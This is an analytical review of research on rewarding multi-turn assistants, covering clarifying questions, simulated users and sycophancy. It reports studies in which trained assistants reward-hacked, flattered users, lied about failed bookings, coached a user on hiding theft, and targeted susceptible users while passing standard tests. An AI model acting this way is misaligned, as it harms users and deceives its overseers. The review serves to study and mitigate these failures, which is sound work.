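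How much an agent needs the extra information from turn rewards depends on how often it already succeeds. The airline model completed 58% of its test tasks before training. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, about 86% of groups of four would contain both a success and a failure, so the outcome reward would usually provide a training signal. On SWE-Gym it rarely did, and partial credit made a large difference. Task length probably matters too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing turn rewards lowered scores by 3.9 points on single-fact questions and 15.2 on multi-hop questions, but the second figure is hard to generalise from because their outcome-only version was unusually weak.

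Tuning could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Modecrua and colleagues estimate that a difference in learning rate accounted for about ten points on the airline tasks, more than the entire effect of turn rewards in several of the other experiments. In a more convincing comparison, researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each kind of reward, train to completion from several seeds, and include the shuffled control throughout. The control would show whether an agent benefits from the placement of the rewards or just from having more of them.

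## Why do assistants rewarded reply by reply guess instead of asking?

A clarifying question helps little until the user answers it, but a next-turn reward scores it before then. At that point, a direct answer usually looks more helpful, even if the assistant had to guess what the user meant, so training on these scores teaches the assistant to guess.

Rewarding each reply separately is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can't reliably compare an answer with a question. To judge the question, they would need to see how the user responds and how that response changes the assistant's next reply.

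### A request with two meanings

An airline customer has booked an outbound and a return flight and writes, "Can you move my flight to Friday?" Suppose 60% of customers who write this mean the outbound flight and 40% mean the return. The assistant can list Friday's outbound flights immediately or ask which flight the customer means. A rater gives 0.8 to a list for the right flight, 0.2 to a list for the wrong one and 0.3 to the question. Guessing then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 on average. If the assistant asks, its second reply always lists the right flights.

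| What the reward counts | Guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Next reply only | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Final answer | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Final answer, minus 0.1 for the extra turn | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Sum of all reply scores | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Average of all reply scores | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The first row amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so the question gets no credit for later rewards. Some researchers propose this myopic optimisation as a safeguard. With these scores, asking would score higher than guessing on the next reply only if the request had more than six equally likely meanings.

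Asking scores higher on the final answer, even after a penalty for the customer's time. But if 90% of customers meant the outbound flight, guessing would score 0.74 and asking 0.70. The scores are equal at about 83%, so a good reward has to train the assistant to judge when to ask, as well as how.

The figures in the table also depend on the conversation ending after a wrong guess. If the customer corrects the assistant instead, a wrong guess adds only one turn, and only for 40% of customers. Guessing then averages 0.76, better than the 0.70 for asking. In this example, asking is better only if a wrong guess reduces the value to the customer by more than 0.25. That could easily happen if the assistant writes a long document on the wrong topic, or if the customer doesn't notice the mistake.

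Adding up the scores of all the replies ranks asking highest, but only because every question adds 0.3, whether or not the assistant needs the answer. Three questions followed by the right list would score 1.7. A wrong guess that the customer then corrects scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, more than the 0.8 for getting it right immediately. Any reward that adds a positive score for each reply encourages the assistant to prolong the conversation. A penalty of 0.1 per turn is too small to remove this incentive, because a needless question would still earn 0.2. Averaging the scores removes the benefit of extra questions, but guessing again scores slightly higher than asking.

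One alternative is to give questions no reward of their own. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, do this in RegretBench, a benchmark for clarifying questions. The assistant gets 1 if it identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for every token it writes and further penalties for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking again once the meaning is clear. They point out that scoring each turn separately can miss an unnecessary question, because the question may be sensible in itself.

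Ta and colleagues penalize the assistant when the simulated user gives an uncertain or off-topic reply, so it can lose points for a good question that the user failed to answer. This makes the score noisier, though it does reflect that asking some users questions is a waste of time.

### How often do assistants ask?

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked important information. They then built a test, VagueBench, by removing information from complete requests. For example, "Summarise this article into five bullet points" might become "work on this article". Because they knew what they had removed, they could check whether an assistant's questions recovered it.

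None of the seven models tested asked a question on more than 11% of the vague requests. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 10.8% on the vaguest set, but it asked on only 1.6% of requests when just the wording that made the goal clear had been removed. Larger models did not consistently ask more often.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can ask good questions but that training has suppressed this ability. As evidence, they report that when a prompt encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked them on 47.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%. But it also asked questions on 42.8% of the complete requests, which needed no clarification, so the prompt did little to improve its judgment of when to ask.

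These tests show that assistants guess, but they can't show that next-turn rewards are the cause. To test that, researchers have to train otherwise similar models on different rewards.

### Letting the rater see what happens next

The smallest change is to choose between the replies after seeing one more exchange. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, call these labels double-turn preferences. They simulate the user's response and the assistant's next reply, and prefer whichever first reply leads to the better outcome. In the airline example, asking would score 0.80 and guessing 0.56. On question-answering tests, models trained on these labels did better than those trained on single-turn labels. The models could also learn when a question was worth asking.

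Shani and colleagues went further and compared entire conversations. They trained a language model to act as a teacher, while a second model played a student who preferred to learn in a particular way, such as by discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher didn't know this preference at the start, so it had to pick up on it during the lesson. The researchers trained teachers with RLHF on three kinds of labels:

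- **Single-turn:** a judge compares two replies at the same point and estimates which will be better for the whole conversation.
- **Continued:** the conversation runs to the end after each reply, and the judge compares the two results.
- **Whole-conversation:** the judge compares two complete conversations that started from the same topic.

Google's Gemini Ultra rated the version trained on whole conversations above the single-turn version 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but only 55% of the time with a 770-million-parameter teacher. A related algorithm, which learned directly from the preferences instead of first converting them into a numerical reward, beat the single-turn version 95% of the time with the larger teacher and 72% with the smaller one.

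The continued labels were no better than the single-turn ones, although they were based on how the conversations actually ended. In a comparison with a smaller judge, the teacher trained on continued labels won 48.5% of the time against the single-turn teacher. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become outdated as training changes the teacher. A reply that failed with the old teacher might work well with one that has learned to follow it up. This may matter less for Zhang, Knox and Choi, since a question and one answer leave little later model behaviour to change.

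No people took part in the teaching experiment. Gemini Ultra labelled the training conversations and also judged the final comparison, so a teacher could do well by learning what Gemini Ultra rates highly. The results also concern teaching in general, and asking questions is only part of teaching.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid outdated continuations by generating new ones in each round of training. Their method, REFUEL, picks a random turn in a conversation and has the current model write two alternative replies, *y* and *y′*. The model then continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores the results as R and R′. The update adjusts the model so that, as nearly as possible,

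(1/η) · [ ln( π(y | s) / π_old(y | s) ) − ln( π(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s) ) ] = R − R′

where *s* is the conversation so far, π and π_old are the new and old models, and η sets the size of the update. The left side measures how much the update favours *y* over *y′*.

In the airline example, asking leads to a final score of 0.80 and guessing to an average of 0.56. With η = 1, the ideal update would multiply the odds of asking over guessing by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Comparing one ask with one guess is much less informative, because the scores are equal when the guess is right and differ by 0.6 when it is wrong.

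REFUEL needs no critic because it compares two actions taken from the same state, like the reruns in Zhang's survey. This requires returning to that state, which is easier with a simulated conversation than with an airline's database.

### How CollabLLM looks ahead

CollabLLM gives each reply a look-ahead reward, based on where the conversation is likely to go next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, calculate it as follows:

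1. The assistant writes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. A user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, responds in the style of the user's earlier messages.
3. The assistant and the simulated user continue for up to *w* more turns, where *w* is the window size.
4. The trainer scores the whole conversation, including the simulated part.
5. The trainer repeats the simulation and averages the scores, which gives the reward for the original reply.

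The score in step 4 is

R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + I

where S measures success at the task and I is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the conversation was. The middle term charges for the text that the user has to read and write, with λ setting the price and a maximum charge of 1.

In the airline example, a window of 0 would give the question a task score of 0, because the conversation doesn't contain an answer yet. With a window of 1, the simulated customer replies, the assistant lists the right flights, and the task score becomes 0.8. A short window can still undervalue a question that only helps much later. The token penalty discourages needless questions, but the interactivity rating could encourage them, so whether the reward favors them overall depends on λ and on the judge.

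Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who wants a Python function to split a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about these choices first. A helpfulness judge rated the code higher. The task score alone was 0 for both replies, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a window of 2 or 3, the question scored much higher.

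The researchers chose that single example to show that the reward works as intended. They also trained models to help write documents, using the same score with different windows. Windows of 1 to 3 gave better documents than a window of 0, and performance generally improved as the window grew. This comparison is their best evidence that looking ahead helps, because only the window changed. They consider a window of 2 a good compromise between performance and the amount of simulation required.

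The main experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B and used three simulated tasks. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging questions, and a CollabLLM model trained on pairs of replies ranked by the look-ahead reward.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: word overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
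| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline. In absolute terms, the gains over the prompted model were 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward included an interactivity rating, so the model was trained directly to improve on it.

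The trained model also asked more clarifying questions on Abg-CoQA, a question-answering test it had not trained on. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. On unambiguous questions, which it should have answered directly, the rate rose from about 10% to 28%. CollabLLM therefore became better at telling the two kinds of question apart, since the gap between the rates grew from 7 to 25 points, but it also asked for clarification needlessly almost three times as often.

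Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a document with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied and finished in 10.4% less time than users of the original model. They spent 15.6% less time than users of the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of CollabLLM users gave their document one of the highest quality ratings, compared with 39% of users of the original model.

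These results are encouraging because they come from real users, and the time saved suggests that most of the questions were worthwhile. But the study compares CollabLLM with models that had no additional training, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead. User comments were mixed. One CollabLLM user said the model asked for information they had already given. A user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", which is closer to flattery than to guessing.

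### Adding a reward for the information gained

Look-ahead rewards take a lot of simulation, and a good question can still score badly if the assistant mishandles the answer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues therefore add an immediate reward for the information a question obtains. Their method, DialogGRPO, gives each question

R = Q + α · min(n, n_max)

where *n* is the number of missing details that the user's reply reveals, and α and n_max set the size and limit of the bonus. Q is the look-ahead value. It is an average over several possible continuations of the final answer's F1 score, which measures how well the answer covers the user's real requirements, minus a charge for each further turn.

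An assistant can't earn the bonus by repeating a question, because only new details count. The look-ahead value also leaves out bonuses for later questions, so the assistant gains nothing by saving up details to ask about one at a time.

The simulations run before training. For each vague request, a larger model, GLM-5.1, suggests several questions, a simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each result. The trainer merges conversations that have uncovered the same details, which turns the tree of conversations into a smaller graph. At each point in the graph, the trainer compares the questions with one another, as GRPO does with rollouts, and trains the assistant to imitate the better ones more strongly. Because all the questions in a group start from the same known details, this largely avoids comparing turns from unlike situations.

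With this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question for 88.4% of the requests with an unclear goal and 91.2% of the vaguest ones, but for only 5.2% of complete requests. The F1 of its final answers to the vaguest requests rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Imitating the best conversations in the graph alone achieved most of this gain, with an F1 of 0.63.

Removing either part of the reward made the results worse.

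| Training | F1, unclear goal | F1, vaguest requests | Details per question, unclear goal | Details per question, vaguest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| No look-ahead value | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| No immediate bonus | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Without the look-ahead value, the assistant still obtained nearly as many details per question, but its answers were worse than those from plain imitation. This fits the idea that a question can uncover new information and still be a poor choice for the rest of the conversation.

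The assistant probably learned when not to ask from training conversations that ended with an answer, since the version trained only by imitation also asked about just 6.4% of complete requests. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison between questions, which they say discourages asking if every question is equally useless. Their formula doesn't seem to do this. If all the questions in a group have the same reward, each has an advantage of 0 and a weight of e⁰ = 1 in the training objective, so the assistant still learns to imitate them.

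The look-ahead value may also be too high. GLM-5.1 could see the missing details when it suggested questions, so the follow-up questions in the continuations may be better than the trained assistant could ask. Shani and colleagues' results suggest that such a mismatch can cancel the benefit of looking ahead, although it evidently did not here.

The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a dataset separate from VagueBench. That was up from 1.1% but far below its rate on VagueBench, so much of what it learned seems specific to the kind of vagueness it trained on.

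### Simulated users are too helpful

All of these methods rely on a simulated user, and VagueBench's is especially cooperative because it reveals a missing detail whenever the assistant asks about it. Real people may ignore the question, answer half of it or change their minds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their results an upper limit.

An overly helpful simulator makes questions look more valuable than they are. Suppose only half of the airline's customers give a clear answer when the assistant asks which flight they mean, and it has to guess for the rest. Asking then scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.58, barely better than the 0.56 for guessing immediately. In training with a simulator that always answers, asking would score 0.70.

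Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulator matters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulated user. In one version, the simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a human user. In another, it was the same model after fine-tuning on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Language-model judges gave each conversation a single score. Afterwards, 283 people compared the assistants side by side while working on a piece of writing.

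| Simulated user in training | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points when it talked to that same simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did well with both simulators, and people preferred it to the other two. Its advantage was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.3% to 61.8% against the untrained assistant.

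When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter role-playing model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, the resulting assistant was not significantly better on WildBench, a test based on real requests. A larger fine-tuned simulator did help. They suspect that a more capable role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user. WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator somewhat, but the human study gave a similar result.

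CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-playing language model, yet people preferred CollabLLM to its untrained version, so training with role-playing simulators can help. CollabLLM started from a larger model, scored the results against a reference solution and gave each reply its own look-ahead reward. Any of these might explain why its results differed from Suh and colleagues'. Their results are still a good reason not to trust an improvement measured only with the simulator used in training.

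### Longer conversations don't fix a bad reward model

Looking further ahead also can't make up for a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong things. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. To check for reward hacking, they also tested the counsellor on MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

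Training first rewarded one reply at a time. The reward model's score kept rising throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. Most of the decline came from the rating for how natural the replies sounded, which fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the rating for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. By the end of training, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

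Training on longer conversations might have prevented this, because the reward model would see the counsellor's earlier replies and could penalize the counsellor for beginning every one the same way. The researchers therefore had the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, averaged the reward model's scores, and gave every reply the same advantage. Similarly to before, the MindEval score improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising.

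The reward model also encouraged many of the same habits. The counsellor asked several questions at once, repeated what the patient had just said, and praised ordinary remarks as "perfect" or "powerful". The first habit is a particular problem when training an assistant to ask more, because a reward model can overrate questions as well as underrate them, and the assistant can learn to ask too many instead of too few.

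This experiment tested longer conversations, not CollabLLM's kind of look-ahead reward. The counsellor's reward was still an average of scores for individual replies, and nothing measured whether the patient ended up better off. If the reward model overrates a reply with three questions, averaging the scores of four such replies does not remove the error.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 examples in which a good reply beat one with a known bad habit. They then trained the counsellor again, one reply at a time. The reward model's score and MindEval still moved in opposite directions, and the counsellor developed mostly different habits.

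Watching for new habits during training worked better. Every five steps, a separate language model read a sample of replies, looked for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for it. A judge then checked every reply against the current list of penalties. With these penalties, the counsellor trained on single replies finished at 3.84 on MindEval instead of 3.39, and the one trained on longer conversations kept its score high. The method can only respond to a habit after it appears in the sampled replies, so the counsellor may have learned it before the penalty takes effect.

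## Does approval after each message teach flattery and manipulation?

Approval given straight after a message can reward flattery as well as guessing. Users may like a reply that doesn't help them, such as praise for a weak poem. They may also rate a reply before they know its consequences, as when an assistant claims to have booked a flight and the customer gives it a thumbs-up before discovering that there is no ticket. The gap between approval and real benefit therefore has two parts:

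immediate approval − benefit = (immediate approval − later approval) + (later approval − benefit)

The table shows both parts for three replies, with illustrative scores out of 10.

| Reply | Approval at once | Approval a month later | Benefit | Error from timing | Error from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a failed booking succeeded | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Praises a weak poem | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
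| Encourages a gambler to keep betting | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Asking the customer again after the trip would expose the false booking, but the poet might stay pleased for years. To find out which error teaches an assistant to flatter, an experiment has to change one and keep the other fixed.

### What do raters prefer?

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and reports it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

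To see whether human ratings encourage this, they analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and they used a statistical model to predict from these labels which reply the rater had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

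Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user's mistake to replies that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because each was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

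This experiment tests approval as a measure, not the effect of when it is given. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions, couldn't look anything up, and never had to act on an answer. Rating the answers later would have helped them only if they had learned the truth in the meantime.

Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. The assistant repeated users' mistakes less often when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, but more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings weren't its only source.

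Agreement is also often the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed more than the other reply, minus how often it agreed less.

| Dataset | Who rated the replies | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
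|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. Chatbot Arena's figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying because its voters were judging replies to their own messages. But it is the largest of the many subgroup results that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, so it may overstate the effect. They did not train any models on these preferences, and nobody in the three datasets rated the same reply again later.

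A language model also decided which replies were too agreeable, so the comparison doesn't show whether the voters noticed any flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a short review of how researchers measure sycophancy, found that none of the studies it covered had measured how people perceive sycophantic replies.

### Training on simulated approval

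Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant directly on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The assistant writes one or two replies to a simulated user.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
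3. The trainer combines the ratings into a score for the conversation. The top sixteenth of conversations count as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the replies in the top conversations more likely and those in the bottom conversations less likely.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from individual examples labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. Users rate single messages, but both replies in a two-reply conversation get the same label, which is close to the merged reward structure.

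The researchers built four kinds of conversation and found harmful behaviour in all of them after only a few rounds of training.

| Conversation | Replies | What users approved of | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | Not hearing about an error | To lie about the booking or discourage it |
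| Advice on a risky action | 2 | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called this "a temporary loan" and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

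The booking conversations are the clearest case of approval that comes too early. The booking tool always failed, but the simulated customer couldn't see this and tended to give a low rating if the assistant mentioned an error. A real customer would eventually discover a lie about the booking, but the simulated customer had to rate the reply before that could happen.

The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the simulated users had no later chance to change their minds. They approved of harmful support or agreement from the start. These cases show that training exploits a poor measure, but they do not show whether a later rating would have been better.

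In the advice conversations, later approval was part of the problem. The simulated user might ask whether to try smoking, then try it, enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Because the trainer combined the ratings, the assistant could earn more by encouraging the user to take the risk. The user gave the later ratings after enjoying smoking but before the harm appeared. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this set-up is unrealistic.

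### Targeting a few susceptible users

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues trained another assistant on therapy conversations in which only some users, the susceptible ones, rewarded harmful support. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

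The rule for choosing training examples may have amplified the minority's influence. If the trainer ranks all conversations together and 2% of users give the highest ratings, those users can supply nearly a third of the top sixteenth of conversations.

In a follow-up experiment, the profile didn't mention gullibility, and susceptible users differed from the others only in whether they liked red or blue. The assistant learned to use that difference. In another experiment, both kinds of user began the conversation identically, so the assistant could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others, so it often misjudged which kind of user it was talking to.

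Common safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but instead of lying to customers, the booking assistant then learned to talk them out of booking. For example, it might question whether the customer really wanted to visit New York in bad weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, and the customer may never notice it.

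Standard tests could also miss the damage. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a test for toxic language, and their scores did not differ when only 2% of users had been susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy conversations. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training.

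Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to Llama. But all the experiments used simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward harmful replies. The results show how training on such approval changes a model, but they don't measure how often real people give it.

### What happened when companies used real approval?

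In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too eager to please. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the rollback began three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, which is a problem with the measure whether or not the timing of the ratings also contributes to sycophancy.

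OpenAI didn't report a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. The account does show that approval can mislead the people who decide whether to release a model. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the positive results.

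Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's AI assistant can react to a message with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts from the message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to the predicted hearts.

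| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

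The assistant also learned from when users tend to give hearts. People often react to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even turn after turn. Summed reply scores create the opposite incentive, to prolong a conversation. The extra goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, since they would raise the total by only about 2% if they were still twice as likely to earn one.

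Han and colleagues varied how much approval counted but not when users gave it, so their experiment doesn't separate the two errors either. They also didn't measure whether the assistant agreed with false claims more often. However, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it would do little to discourage false but pleasing answers.

### Is approval still useful?

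A rating can be a poor measure of benefit and still contain useful information. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness scores were generally positively correlated, and that the messages people tended to like included correct factual answers. But helpfulness fell when they increased the weight on hearts, perhaps because the model found easier ways to please people than being more helpful.

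New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were also more likely to be active one to two weeks later. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of returning. This correlation doesn't establish that hearts measure lasting satisfaction, because people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the version with the highest weight raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which would correspond to about 0.02% higher odds of returning. Users may also return without benefiting, as when a gambler comes back to an assistant that encourages gambling.

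Across ten versions of the assistant, the average score from Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. The score is therefore useful for forecasting approval, but it doesn't measure whether the approved replies were good for people.

### Flattery without approval

An assistant can become more sycophantic without any ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models to imitate replies that had been rewritten in a warmer style but were meant to keep the same content. On questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user stated a false belief, the difference grew to 11 points.

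To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, the researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

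These results don't rule out approval as a cause of flattery. Approval may favour warmth, which then makes the assistant more likely to agree with mistakes. Han and colleagues observed the first step when training on hearts made replies more cheerful, and Ibrahim and colleagues observed the second. Neither study tested both steps together.

Automated judges can also introduce flattery, even when no agent has learned to exploit them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded replies that avoided correcting a user's factual errors. The researchers then used GRPO to train separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value.

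Models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had selected them because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

Giving a model information about the user can increase flattery without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Since the GPT-4o update changed both memory and the use of ratings, either could have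 contributed to its sycophancy.

### Would later approval be better?

Rating a whole conversation instead of each reply may not help much. A conversation with a booking assistant ends before the customer travels, so a false confirmation can still earn a high rating. A user who likes hearing that their political views are right will probably also like a whole conversation of agreement. Baldo and colleagues' counsellor developed bad habits even when it trained on longer conversations.

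None of these experiments changes only the timing of approval. Williams and colleagues' four kinds of conversation differ in when consequences appear, but also in subject, length and what the simulated users like. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to show whether longer ones led to more manipulation. CollabLLM compared rewards that differed only in how many future turns they counted, but those rewards measured success at writing a document, not the user's approval, and the comparison didn't measure flattery.

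The booking conversations would be a good place to test whether the timing of ratings matters. A trainer could keep the same simulated customers, training method and number of ratings, but have one group of customers rate the assistant immediately and the other after trying to check in for their flight. If early approval causes the lying, the assistant trained on later ratings should lie less. The delay should make little difference to political flattery unless something changes the user's mind in the meantime.

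Later ratings from real users would be harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that signals can be difficult to model if they are very long-term, such as whether a user returns, or if they have little connection to a particular reply. A customer's rating after a trip might also reflect a delayed flight or a lost suitcase, so the trainer would need many more ratings to detect the effect of one message.

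## Can training on immediate approval alone be a safeguard?

Some safety researchers propose training agents only on immediate approval, even though this can teach an assistant to guess and to flatter. When training also counts later rewards, an agent can learn to set up an exploit at one turn and collect the reward several turns later. People who check the agent's work may not recognise the first move as part of an exploit.

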